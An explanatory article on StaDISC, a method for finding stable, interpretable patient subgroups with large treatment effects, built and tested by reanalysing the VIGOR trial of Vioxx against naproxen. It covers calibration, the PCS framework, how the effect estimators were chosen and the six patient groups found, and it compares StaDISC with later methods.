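# StaDISC: Finding Stable Patient Subgroups in Randomized Trials

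## The question, the Vioxx trial and the terms needed

StaDISC (Stable Discovery of Interpretable Subgroups via Calibration) is a statistical procedure for finding groups of patients in a randomized trial on whom a treatment has an unusually large effect. Seven researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it while reanalysing VIGOR, a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies* (Dwivedi, Tan and colleagues, International Statistical Review, 2020) presented the procedure and six patient groups that it picked out.

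A trial's main result is usually the treatment's average effect across all participants. That average can hide a group that benefits greatly, or one that suffers most of the harm. StaDISC looks for such groups in three steps. First, the analyst fits many effect estimators, which are statistical or machine-learning methods that predict the treatment's effect from a patient's characteristics. The analyst checks these predictions against the effects observed in groups of patients with similar predictions. Second, the analyst ranks the estimators by how well they hold up under reasonable changes to the data and averages the best ones into a single estimator. Third, a search procedure finds a few plain descriptions of the patients with the strongest predicted effects that a doctor could apply, such as "elderly and has used steroids".

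### Average, conditional and subgroup effects

The vocabulary comes from the Neyman-Rubin model of causal inference. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what happens if the patient takes the treatment, and Y(0), what happens under the comparison. In VIGOR the treatment is Vioxx and the comparison is naproxen, an older painkiller. An outcome equals 1 if the patient has the adverse event in question and 0 if not. The effect on one patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the analysis uses three averages of it:

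- The average treatment effect (ATE) is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]: the risk under the treatment minus the risk under the comparison, over all patients.
- The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x]: the same difference for patients with characteristics x.
- The subgroup effect is E[CATE(X) | X in G]: the CATE averaged over the patients in a defined group G.

A negative value means that Vioxx lowers the risk relative to naproxen.

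Nobody ever sees both potential outcomes of the same patient, because each patient takes only one of the two drugs. For groups, randomization gets round this. Chance alone decides who takes which drug, so the event rate among the Vioxx patients in a group is a fair estimate of what the whole group's rate would be on Vioxx, and likewise for naproxen. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference-in-means estimate:

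> Estimated effect in G = (events among Vioxx patients in G ÷ number of Vioxx patients in G) − (events among naproxen patients in G ÷ number of naproxen patients in G)

If G contains everyone, the result is an estimate of the ATE.

The same subtraction does not work for the CATE. Dwivedi and colleagues described each patient by 16 yes-or-no features, which allow up to 65,536 profiles, but the trial had only 8,076 patients. Most profiles therefore have no patients, or none on one of the drugs. An effect estimator predicts the effect for these profiles by learning from patients with similar ones, and its predictions may be wrong.

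Predicted treatment effects cannot be checked patient by patient. Suppose an estimator predicts that Vioxx would lower a certain woman's risk of a stomach bleed by six percentage points, but she took naproxen and had no bleed. Her outcome cannot be used to check the prediction, because nobody knows what would have happened to her on Vioxx. A model that predicts bleeds does not have this problem, since each new patient's outcome can be observed. Statisticians have proposed stand-in measures of error, but Dwivedi and colleagues object that these are noisy and have no scale for telling a good score from a bad one. The evidence for these measures also comes from simulations, often with much stronger signals than those in real trials. StaDISC instead scores each estimator on its calibration in groups of patients, where the difference in means can be calculated.

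### The VIGOR trial

Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes. Blocking cyclooxygenase-2 eases inflammation and pain, while blocking cyclooxygenase-1 weakens the protection of the stomach lining and hampers clotting. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks only cyclooxygenase-2, and Merck ran the VIGOR trial to establish that it was easier on the gut. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results. The trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. They were at least 50 years old, or at least 40 if they were on long-term steroids, and they expected to need such painkillers for a year or more. The trial randomly assigned 4,047 of them to 50 mg of Vioxx a day and 4,029 to 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Median follow-up was nine months. *Rofecoxib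 Has Less GI Toxicity Than Other NSAIDs* (Kirchner, 2001) points out that the Vioxx dose was twice the maximum that US regulators had approved for long-term use.

The main outcome was a GI event, meaning a confirmed perforation, obstruction, bleed or symptomatic ulcer of the upper gut. There were 56 on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen. The rates are 56 ÷ 4,047 = 1.38% and 121 ÷ 4,029 = 3.00%, so the estimated ATE is about −1.6 percentage points. CVT events are confirmed thrombotic cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes caused by clots. There were 41 on Vioxx (1.01%) and 18 on naproxen (0.45%), so the estimated ATE is about +0.6 percentage points. Over the length of the trial, switching 1,000 such patients from naproxen to Vioxx would have meant about 16 fewer patients with a GI event and about 6 more with a CVT event.

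These averages are fairly precise, with standard errors of roughly 0.3 points for GI events and 0.2 for CVT events. In a group with a tenth of the patients and the same event rates, the standard errors grow by a factor of √10, to about 1.0 and 0.6 points. The error for CVT events is then as large as the average effect, so a group's harm would have to be several times the average to distinguish it from the rest. VIGOR is typical, because sponsors usually pay for only enough patients to detect the average effect.

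Bombardier and colleagues reported the cardiovascular result as a lower rate of heart attacks on naproxen (0.1%, against 0.4% on Vioxx) and suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial's design had not specified a separate analysis of cardiovascular events. Because naproxen hampers clotting and VIGOR had no placebo arm, the trial's data could not show whether naproxen was protective or Vioxx was harmful. Mukherjee (2001), drawing partly on submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), estimated that the risk of a confirmed CVT event on Vioxx was 2.38 times the risk on naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00). The protective explanation failed when APPROVe, a trial in patients with a history of colon polyps, found more cardiovascular events on Vioxx than on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). A year later Curfman,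 Morrissey and Drazen (2005), the editors of the journal that had published the VIGOR report, warned readers in *Expression of Concern* of inaccuracies in the report's data. Dwivedi and colleagues worked from the trial's patient files rather than the published tables.

There were early signs that the harm fell unevenly. About 4% of the patients met the FDA's criteria for taking aspirin to prevent a further cardiovascular event but were not taking it. According to Bombardier and colleagues, these patients made up 38% of those who had heart attacks. For GI events, the researchers found that Vioxx's relative risk was similar across groups defined by sex, ethnicity, steroid use and other characteristics. It differed only between patients who were infected with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and those who were not (P = 0.04).

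StaDISC looks for variation in the CATE, which can exist even when the relative risk is the same for everyone. If a drug halves everyone's risk, a patient who starts at 10% has a reduction of five percentage points, and a patient who starts at 2% has a reduction of one. The CATE is a difference in risk, so it is five times as large for the first patient. Dwivedi and colleagues wanted to find patients for whom Vioxx cut GI risk significantly without adding to CVT risk, and to describe them simply enough that a doctor could justify the prescription. They ran the procedure separately for each outcome, looking for the largest reductions in GI events and the largest increases in CVT events, and then checked how each group fared on the other outcome.

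### The PCS framework

A search through thousands of possible groups will always turn up some with large effects, many of them by luck. To decide which to believe, the team used the PCS framework, a standard for data analysis named after predictability, computability and stability. Yu and Kumbier (2019) set it out in *Veridical Data Science*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2020. Bin Yu is also a senior author of the StaDISC paper.

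Predictability means that a model should predict data not used to fit it before anyone interprets the model. Computability means that the analysis must be feasible on the available computers, which matters because the other two principles require running it many times. Stability means that a conclusion should hold under perturbations, which are reasonable changes to the data or to the analyst's choices.

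PCS goes beyond ordinary statistics in its treatment of stability. The standard errors above measure sampling error, which is how much an estimate would change if chance had drawn other patients from the same population. Analysts also decide at what age a patient counts as elderly, whether to include events that the trial's committee did not confirm, and which algorithm to fit. Standard errors do not reflect that a competent colleague might decide differently. Yu and Kumbier write the result of interest as T(D, λ), where D is a version of the data and λ is a model. The analyst discards the models that predict badly, recomputes T for every remaining combination of D and λ, and reports how much the results vary. Ordinary sampling error is the special case in which the model stays fixed and D varies only by resampling the patients.

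Rewolinski and Yu (2025) give some evidence of how much such choices matter in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*. Graduate students at Berkeley each cleaned the same medical dataset with guidance from a clinician, and they handled missing and inconsistent entries very differently. Models fitted to the different cleaned versions varied in accuracy about as much as models fitted to random resamples of a single version, so an analyst who reported only the sampling error would have left out a similarly large source of uncertainty. Rewolinski and Yu also extend predictability beyond strict prediction to any check against reality, including checks against what experts in the field already know. They list StaDISC among the framework's successes, but Yu is also an author of the StaDISC paper, so the listing is not an outside endorsement.

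Analysts have to choose the perturbations, and a short or convenient list will make an unstable result look stable. Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice is subjective, but argue that the probability models behind ordinary confidence intervals are also chosen, often with poor justification. They ask analysts to publish their reasons along with their code. Dwivedi and colleagues posted their notebooks, which lets critics see the choices but does not make the list of perturbations complete.

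Stability checks have proved informative in at least one other medical setting. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* (Kornblith, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applied PCS to a seven-item rule for spotting children with abdominal injuries that need urgent treatment. Three of the seven items proved stable. In a separate set of 2,188 children, those three caught 60 of the 62 serious injuries, as many as the full rule. In the original data, however, dropping the other four items meant missing 11 more injured children, so an unstable item can still be useful.

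Dwivedi and colleagues call their paper the first articulation of PCS for causal inference. This extension is difficult because the usual reality check compares predictions with observed values, and treatment effects can't be observed directly. Yu and Kumbier had also been cautious about causal claims, treating predictable and stable findings as good candidates for experiments, not as replacements for them. VIGOR was itself an experiment, so for any group fixed in advance, the difference in event rates is a fair estimate of Vioxx's effect relative to naproxen. The estimate can mislead if groups are chosen after seeing who had events, and the main protection is to hold back some patients' data while choosing the groups.

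### Features and data splits

From the trial's records the team extracted 16 yes-or-no features, listed here with the share of patients who have each.

| Kind | Features |
|---|---|
| Demographic | male (20%), white (68%), living in the US (43%), elderly (29%), obese (27%) |
| Lifestyle | smokes at least one cigarette a day (47%), has at least one alcoholic drink a week (26%) |
| Medical history | earlier GI event (8%), hypertension (30%), high cholesterol (8%), diabetes (6%), atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (6%), met the FDA's criteria for preventive aspirin (4%) |
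| Earlier drug use | steroids (56%), naproxen (19%), anti-inflammatory painkillers of any kind (83%) |

"Obese" means a body-mass index above 30. "Elderly" means an adjusted age above 65, which is the patient's age multiplied by US life expectancy and divided by life expectancy in the patient's country. A 60-year-old from a country where life expectancy is nine-tenths that of the US has an adjusted age of about 67 and so counts as elderly. The files had no marker for an earlier GI event, so the team searched the medical histories for relevant terms and found 630 patients with one, the same total as in the original report. Few entries were missing. The team counted 35 patients without a recorded height or weight as not obese.

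Coding every feature as yes or no simplifies the later search and leaves the estimators less room to fit noise. It also discards information, since patients aged 66 and 85 are coded the same for age. The original report found that relative risks differed on only one characteristic, *Helicobacter pylori* infection. This is not among the 16 features, so StaDISC could not have found a group defined by it.

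For each outcome separately, the team then held out a random 20% of the patients (1,616 people) as a test set and did not use it until the groups were final. The other 6,460 formed the training data. CVT events were too rare to set aside a further validation set, so the team used four-fold cross-validation. This divides the training data into quarters, fits each estimator on three of them and checks it on the fourth, the validation fold, repeating until each quarter has been the validation fold once.

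All these splits were stratified by treatment and outcome together. The team sorted patients into four classes (Vioxx with an event, Vioxx without, naproxen with, naproxen without) and drew the same fraction from each, because events were rare. Only 18 naproxen patients had a CVT event, and a plain random draw of 20% would have about a 10% chance of including at most one of them, which would make the comparison in the test set nearly useless. Stratifying guarantees three or four. It also forces the ATE in the test set to match the ATE in the training data, so the test set can only check the effects within groups. The event counts are still small, with about 35 GI events and 11 or 12 CVT events in each validation fold, and 12 CVT events in the CVT test set.

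## Checking and choosing the effect estimators

Dwivedi and colleagues fitted 18 effect estimators to each outcome, because theory gives little guidance on which will work best in a particular trial. Fourteen were meta-learners, which turn ordinary prediction methods into effect estimators. The prediction methods were lasso (a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero), logistic regression, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and gradient-boosted trees (trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier trees). The team left out neural networks because the trial was small and its signal weak.

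| Family | How it predicts the effect | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner | Fits a single model of the outcome, with the drug as one of its inputs. Predicts each patient's risk on Vioxx and on naproxen, and subtracts. | 2 |
| T-learner | Fits one model to the Vioxx patients and another to the naproxen patients, and subtracts their predictions. | 4 |
| X-learner | Starts like a T-learner, then uses the two models to fill in each patient's missing outcome. Further models learn to predict the resulting differences. | 4 |
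| R-learner | Predicts each patient's outcome without using the drug, then finds the effects that best explain how patients on each drug depart from that prediction. | 4 |
| Causal tree | Splits patients by their features into branches with different effects, and estimates the effect in each final branch. | 2 |
| Causal forest | Averages many causal trees. | 2 |

The causal tree and forest each had two versions, one requiring at least 50 patients in a final branch and the other at least 200. Only 0.7% of VIGOR's patients had a CVT event, so a branch of 50 would contain less than one event on average.

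One R-learner predicted an effect of zero for every patient on GI events, and three estimators did so on CVT events. That left 17 estimators for GI events and 15 for CVT events. One of the three dropped for CVT events was an S-learner built on boosted trees. Leng and Dimmery (2024), in *Calibration of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, note that tree-based S-learners tend to shrink predicted effects towards zero.

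### The calibration score

Calibration comes from weather forecasting. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 40% of the days given a 40% chance of rain. StaDISC applies the same test to treatment effects:

1. Fit an estimator on three quarters of the training data. Sort those patients by predicted effect into five bins of equal size, and note the cut-offs.
2. Use the same cut-offs to sort the patients in the validation fold.
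3. In each bin, take the gap between the average predicted effect and the observed effect (the difference in event rates between the two drugs), ignoring its sign.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the patients. This is the calibration score, and lower is better.
5. Calculate the score again with the ATE as the prediction for everyone, and compare the two:

> Pseudo-R² = 1 − (calibration score of the estimator ÷ calibration score of the ATE)

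A value of 1 means that predicted and observed effects agree in every bin. A value of 0 means the estimator does no better than the ATE, and negative values, which have no lower limit, mean it does worse.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The ATE is −1.6 percentage points, and for simplicity the predictions are the same in both sets of patients.

| Bin | Predicted effect | Observed, training | Observed, validation |
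|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | −5.0 | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| 5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

In the training data, the estimator's gaps are 0.5, 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 4.0. Predicting −1.6 for everyone gives gaps that add up to 6.6, so the pseudo-R² is 1 − 4.0 ÷ 6.6 = 0.39. In the validation fold, the corresponding totals are 8.8 and 8.0, so the pseudo-R² is 1 − 8.8 ÷ 8.0 = −0.10. The estimator has overfitted to chance patterns that do not recur in new patients. However, the first bin still has the strongest effect in the validation fold, so an analyst who only wants to find the patients with the strongest effects could use this estimator.

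### Poor predictions, useful top groups

The team divided the VIGOR training data into four folds in three random ways, which gave 12 validation folds for each estimator. The pseudo-R² was between 0 and 1 on the training folds, but its mean on the validation folds was negative for both outcomes.

Chance accounts for part of this. A bin in a validation fold has about 320 patients, with about seven GI events or two CVT events. For GI events, the standard error of the observed effect in a bin is roughly 1.6 percentage points, as large as the ATE. Even an estimator that gave every patient's true CATE would therefore score well below 1. The score also has no lower limit, so a few bad folds can drag down the mean. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, describe a related problem: trials sized to measure the average effect have enough patients for only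 a few coarse bins, which bias the estimated error. They propose multiplying two separate estimates of each error, so that chance deviations tend to cancel out instead of adding up.

Predictions for the top groups were much more reliable. Dwivedi and colleagues report that the bin with the strongest predicted effect also had the strongest observed effect in about 90% of checks for GI events and about 80% for CVT events. Averaging their figures for the individual estimators gives 88% and 72%, so the reported 80% is somewhat high. With five bins, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The middle bins were in the predicted order only about half the time. Performance also varied between estimators. For CVT events, the T-learner with boosted trees put the right bin on top in only 8% of checks, while the T-learner with lasso did so in every check.

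The roughly 200 checks per outcome behind these percentages are far from independent. All 12 folds come from the same 6,460 patients, and the estimators often pick up the same patterns. The team had also used one of the three divisions to tune the estimators' settings.

Dwivedi and colleagues describe good calibration as necessary but not sufficient for a good estimator. A bin whose predicted and observed effects both average −5 points would look perfectly calibrated even if half its patients had a true effect of −10 points and the other half had none. Pseudo-R² values are also hard to compare between estimators, because each estimator sorts patients into its own bins. The team therefore stopped relying on the predictions as a whole and used only the top groups.

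Poor scores also occur outside VIGOR. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) applied StaDISC's pseudo-R² to the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin in 19,435 patients. Of the 16 methods for which they could calculate it, 15 had positive scores in the training data, but only two did in the test data: a causal forest (0.05) and an X-learner built on Bayesian regression trees (0.43). A T-learner with random forests fell from 0.25 to −5.86. For the T-learner with logistic regression, groups with stronger predicted effects had stronger observed effects in the training data but not in the test data. Because these methods do not always find reliable top groups, the groups need to be checked in each trial.

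Simulations support the same conclusion. *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials* (2025) tested 18 methods on simulated data based on two large education experiments. None predicted individual effects with high accuracy. An S-learner performed best on average. It used Bayesian regression trees, a prediction method the StaDISC team did not try.

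### Later calibration methods

StaDISC uses calibration to decide what to trust, and leaves the predictions as they are. Leng and Dimmery, who compare their method directly with StaDISC, correct them. They also sort people into bins by predicted effect, but then fit a straight line:

> Corrected effect = α + β × predicted effect

Bins with more precise observed effects count for more in the fit. A statistical test checks whether the original predictions needed correcting, or whether α = 0 and β = 1 would fit about as well. In an experiment on Facebook, a T-learner with random forests put the groups in the right order but greatly understated the size of the effects, which a straight line can correct. When β is positive, the correction leaves the order unchanged, so it cannot repair a wrong order and would not alter the top group of any single estimator in VIGOR.

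The number of bins is another weak point, because five is an arbitrary choice and a different number could change the score. Leng and Dimmery choose the number by cross-validation. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) avoids bins. It orders patients from smallest to largest predicted benefit and keeps a running total of observed minus predicted benefit. The total fluctuates randomly around zero if the predictions are calibrated and drifts if they are not. The size of the drift gives a p-value, whereas StaDISC's score has no such test.

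In simulations with calibrated predictions, the new test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as intended, even with only 500 patients. But the simulated events were common, with baseline risks of roughly 25% to 75%, while those in VIGOR were between 0.4% and 3%. For convenience, Sadatsafavi and colleagues also assume in their derivation that no two patients have the same predicted effect, but VIGOR's yes-or-no features would violate this assumption.

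Other methods make recalibration easier. *Orthogonal Causal Calibration* (2024) converts each patient's data into a stand-in for the unobservable effect, so that any standard calibration method can correct the predictions. *Causal Isotonic Calibration for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* removes the need to set aside patients for the correction, which would help in a trial with as few events as VIGOR. Binning is still used, however. *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) plots predicted against observed benefit in five bins and also includes measures based on smoothed curves.

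### Ranking the estimators

To choose between estimators, Dwivedi and colleagues measured how clearly the effect in each one's top group differed from the trial average. For a group G, they calculated a t-statistic:

> t = (estimated effect in G − estimated ATE) ÷ standard error of that difference

The patients in G also count towards the ATE, so the two estimates overlap. The standard error (SE) allows for this:

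> SE² = the sum, over the two drugs, of (share of the drug's patients outside G)² × (variance in G ÷ number in G + variance outside G ÷ number outside G)

Here "variance" means the variance of the outcome among patients on that drug, and "number" means the number of those patients. A good top group has a strongly negative t-statistic for GI events and a strongly positive one for CVT events. In a single test planned in advance, a value of 1.65 in the expected direction corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and 1.96 to 0.025. The team reported t-statistics instead of p-values because readers often misinterpret p-values.

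For each of seven perturbations, StaDISC averaged each estimator's t-statistics over four validation folds and five sizes of top group. These groups ranged from the 10% of patients with the strongest predicted effects to the top 50%.

| Perturbation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original random division into four folds | Starting point for comparison |
| Second random division | Whether the result depends on how chance divided the patients |
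| Third random division | The same |
| Division by date of enrolment | Whether patterns hold for patients who joined at a different time |
| "Elderly" starts at an adjusted age of 60, not 65 | Whether the age threshold matters |
| Body-mass index above 25 replaces "obese" (above 30) | Whether the weight threshold matters |
| All reported events count, not only confirmed ones | Whether the definition of the outcome matters |

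The last change adds 13 GI events to the 177 confirmed ones and 25 CVT events to the 59 confirmed ones. The estimators kept the settings tuned on the original division throughout.

The team kept every estimator that ranked in the top ten under all seven perturbations. That left six for GI events: all four X-learners, and the T-learners with lasso and random forests. It left five for CVT events: the S-learner with random forests, the X-learner with boosted trees, and the T-learners with lasso, logistic regression and random forests. For GI events, for example, the team dropped the T-learner with logistic regression because it came 13th when patients were divided by enrolment date, even though it had the best score on the original division.

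### How demanding the selection was

For CVT events, the top-ten rule is lenient under any one perturbation, since it removes only the worst five of 15 estimators. Passing under all seven is harder: if the rankings were random and independent, fewer than one estimator would do so on average. Five did, so the rankings were fairly consistent. Some consistency was inevitable, however, because all seven perturbations reuse the same 6,460 patients. An unusual cluster of events among those patients could rank the same estimators highly every time. Detecting this requires data from other patients, which is why the held-out test set and the second trial matter.

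The seven perturbations also vary the analysis less than their number suggests, because one is the original analysis and two others only reshuffle the patients. None of the seven changes the tuning, the other 14 features or the top-ten rule.

Several estimators were kept or dropped because of differences too small to show which is better. Of the six estimators kept for GI events, the X-learner with lasso (−1.28 against −1.27) and the X-learner with logistic regression (−0.96 against −0.95) each made the cut by a t-statistic difference of only 0.01 under one perturbation. For CVT events, the X-learner with random forests missed the cut under only one perturbation, where its t-statistic matched that of the tenth-place estimator to two decimal places.

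The rule also compares the estimators only with each other, so some could pass even if all of them were poor. The average t-statistics of those that passed ranged from −0.96 to −1.88 for GI events and from 0.89 to 1.45 for CVT events. These values are modest, partly because each t-statistic was computed on a single fold, with a quarter of the training patients. Combining four separate folds that average −1.5 would give a t-statistic of about −3, but this would overstate the evidence because the team used the same folds to choose the estimators.

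### Averaging the survivors

The final estimator for each outcome is the simple average of the remaining estimators' predictions. The team averaged them partly for stability and partly to save computation, since the next step then has to describe only one estimator's top groups.

| Size of top group | Average t, GI events | Average t, CVT events |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 10% | −1.32 | 1.28 |
| Strongest 20% | −1.58 | 1.03 |
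| Strongest 30% | −1.47 | 0.85 |
| Strongest 40% | −1.02 | 0.71 |
| Strongest 50% | −0.81 | 0.57 |

Averaging the estimators did not give the top groups stronger t-statistics. Over the five group sizes, the combined GI estimator has a mean t-statistic of −1.24, while its six members have means between −1.42 and −1.53 on the same 12 folds. The combined CVT estimator has a mean of 0.89, and its members have means between 1.02 and 1.14. The GI members are also similar to one another, since all four X-learners use lasso in their second stage. Even with equal weights, an estimator with more widely spread predictions has more influence on the order of the patients. Rescaling each estimator before averaging, as Leng and Dimmery do, could reduce this imbalance.

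For GI events, the team selected the top 20% and top 30% of patients, the groups with the two highest absolute t-statistics. For CVT events, it selected the top 10% and added the top 20% because the smaller group might contain too few events. Each combined estimator had 12 versions, each leaving out a different validation fold. At the chosen sizes, any two versions agreed on 75% to 82% of the top group on average. Any two versions also shared at least about two-thirds of the patients used to fit them, which explains some of that agreement.

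## Turning predicted effects into plain patient groups

The averaged estimator predicts the treatment's effect on each patient, such as a drop of four percentage points in the risk of a GI event. A doctor could rank patients by predicted effect but could not see why one ranks above another, because each prediction is an average from five or six models. Dwivedi and colleagues argue that people who make high-stakes decisions want rules they can check against their own knowledge and justify to patients and regulators. Komura, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, add that doctors already use simple thresholds, such as starting a high-intensity statin when a patient's ten-year cardiovascular risk reaches 20%.

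The last step of StaDISC, called CellSearch, describes the top group using cells, such as "elderly and has used steroids". No single cell matched a top group well, so the team used several. A patient belongs to the described group if at least one cell applies.

Separate cells can overlap, and they avoid a restriction of the more familiar decision tree, in which every branch depends on the first split. If a tree first splits patients by whether they had an earlier GI event, it can only describe elderly steroid users as two separate groups, those with such an event and those without. Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed another option, comparing the average characteristics of the most and least affected patients. This might show that the most affected patients are older and use more steroids, but not whether the combination matters.

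### How CellSearch works

The team first cut the 16 features to nine for GI events and ten for CVT events, to save computation and reduce overfitting. It gave each feature two scores. The first was how much more common the feature was inside the top group than outside it. The second, which accounts for the other features, was the feature's weight in a logistic regression that predicts who is in the top group. The team averaged each score over the 12 versions of the estimator and both sizes of top group, then kept every feature that ranked in the top eight on either score.

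Cells in the published results use at most three features. With that limit, cutting the 16 features to nine for GI events reduces the number of possible cells from 4,992 to 834. The nine features exclude sex, smoking and diabetes, so no group for GI events can be defined by them. The ten features kept for CVT events exclude steroid use and hypertension, so groups for that outcome can't use those two.

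The search then runs as follows:

1. Score every possible cell, up to a chosen number of features, by the number of its patients inside the top group minus the number outside it.
2. List the cells whose scores are not negative and are within a tolerance of the best score. The tolerance is 5% of the size of the top group.
3. Drop any cell that lies within another cell on the list. This favours shorter descriptions.
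4. Pick one of the remaining cells at random.
5. Remove its patients and repeat. Stop after three rounds, or earlier if no cell scores above zero.

The numbers in this example are invented. The top group has 1,000 patients, so the tolerance is 50. Cell A is "elderly, has used steroids and has hypertension", and cell B is "elderly and has used steroids".

| Cell | Inside the top group | Outside | Score |
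|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 50 | 400 |
| B, which contains A | 500 | 130 | 370 |

Cell A has the best score, but B is only 30 points behind, so both go on the list. The search then drops A because it lies within B. B has a simpler description and includes 50 more patients from the top group, but also 80 more from outside it.

Suppose the search picks B and removes its 630 patients. Cell C had 300 patients inside the top group and 120 outside, but 200 of the 300 and 30 of the 120 were also in B. C's score therefore falls from 300 − 120 = 180 to 100 − 90 = 10. Cell D has 150 patients inside and 60 outside, none of them in B, so its score stays at 90 and now beats C's. Removing patients steers the search towards parts of the top group that it has not yet described.

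Because the pick is random, two cells that describe the top group about equally well will each turn up in some of the runs. An analyst who always took the best score would see only one of them.

A cell scores above zero only if more than half of its patients are in the top group, so the size of the top group limits how broad such a cell can be. If the top group is 10% of all patients, a cell that covers more than 20% of all patients cannot score above zero, even if it contains the whole top group.

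CellSearch also works only with yes-or-no features, and StaDISC fitted its estimators to the same simplified features. Komura and colleagues instead predict effects from the original measurements and convert the measurements into clinical categories only when describing the groups. They tried this on a trial of an intensive lifestyle programme for people with type 2 diabetes. A decision tree split patients at a blood-sugar level (HbA1c) of 6.85% when it used the original measurements, and at 7%, a threshold doctors already use, when it used clinical categories.

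### The stability score and the six groups

The team ran CellSearch five times on each of the 12 versions of a top group, or 60 runs for each size of top group. The full set of cells changed from run to run, but certain cells, or narrower versions of them, kept recurring. The team therefore judged each cell separately:

> Stability score of cell C = the sum, over all runs, of (size of each picked cell that is C or lies within C ÷ size of C) ÷ number of runs

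Suppose 24 of the 60 runs pick C itself, and another 12 pick a narrower cell with half as many patients. The score is (24 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 60 = 50%.

The team averaged each cell's scores for the two sizes of top group and kept the cells whose average was above one third, which left three for each outcome. In the table, the smaller and larger top groups are the strongest 20% and 30% for GI events, and the strongest 10% and 20% for CVT events.

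| Outcome | Group | Patients in VIGOR | Smaller top group | Larger top group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI | Had an earlier GI event | 630 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| GI | Has used steroids and has hypertension | 1,246 | 36% | 54% | 45% |
| GI | Has used steroids and is elderly | 1,121 | 37% | 48% | 42% |
| CVT | Met the FDA's criteria for preventive aspirin but was not taking it | 321 | 82% | 50% | 66% |
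| CVT | Male and elderly | 494 | 70% | 57% | 64% |
| CVT | Has atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 454 | 32% | 54% | 43% |

Together the GI groups cover 2,376 patients (29.4% of the trial) and the CVT groups 891 (11.0%). All 321 patients in the aspirin group also have atherosclerotic disease, so the aspirin rule adds nobody to the CVT total. Dwivedi and colleagues kept both CVT groups because they suspected that a larger group at risk of harm contained a smaller one at especially high risk. The scores fit that idea, since the aspirin group appeared more often in the smaller top group and the wider disease group appeared more often in the larger one.

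The cut-off of one third has no theoretical basis. This hardly matters for GI events, because the fourth cell scored only 21%, so any cut-off between 21% and 42% would give the same three groups. The choice is less clear for CVT events, because "male" just missed with an average of 31%, and "elderly and smokes" scored 25%.

The result for "male" also depends on how the team applied the formula. Its 31% is the average of 62% for the larger top group and 0% for the smaller one. Men are 20.3% of the patients, so "male" had almost no chance of being picked for a top group of 10%. Under the formula, runs that picked "male and elderly", a subset of "male", should still have raised its score. That cell scored 70% for the smaller top group and contains about 30% of the men, so "male" should have scored at least 20% there. That would bring its average to about 41%, enough to pass. The published table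 seems to list zero for any cell that no run picked directly. Applying the formula in full would have added a group of more than 1,600 men, over three times the number of elderly men.

These scores are also a narrower test than the one used to choose the estimators. The 60 runs vary only the random split of the patients and which near-best cell the search picked, not the age threshold or whether unconfirmed events are included. Because CellSearch does not use data on who had an event, a high score means only that a cell consistently describes the patients with the strongest predicted effects. Those predictions could still be wrong. The observed effects in the six groups, covered in the next section, are a separate check.

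### Causal distillation trees

*Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2026) describes predicted effects with a single decision tree. Its method, causal distillation trees, first fits an effect estimator, called the teacher, and then fits a small tree to the teacher's predictions instead of the raw outcomes. The predictions are less noisy, so the tree is less likely to split on chance patterns. The method then estimates the effect in each final branch using a separate set of patients, usually half the data.

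Huang and colleagues class StaDISC with methods that sort patients by predicted effect without describing who is in each group. That is true of StaDISC's top groups, but Huang and colleagues overlook CellSearch, which describes patient groups much as their tree does. The tree, however, puts every patient in exactly one group, including groups with little or no benefit, while CellSearch describes only the patients with the strongest predicted effects.

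To choose a teacher, Huang and colleagues refit the trees on random resamples of the data and measure how similar the resulting groups are. To compare two trees, they take each patient in a group and count the other patients who share a group with that patient in both trees, then those who share one in at least one tree. They add up each count over the group's patients and divide the first total by the second to get the group's score. The average score over all groups in both trees is the Jaccard Subgroup Similarity Index, which runs from 0 to 1. In a made-up example with six patients in two groups of three, moving one patient to the other group lowers the index from 1 to 0.45. The index covers the whole set of groups, whereas StaDISC scores each cell separately.

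In simulations with 500 patients and ten features, teachers with a higher index usually led to more accurate groups. But Huang and colleagues warn that the index does not measure bias, so a teacher that makes the same mistake on every resample can score well. StaDISC's stability score has the same weakness.

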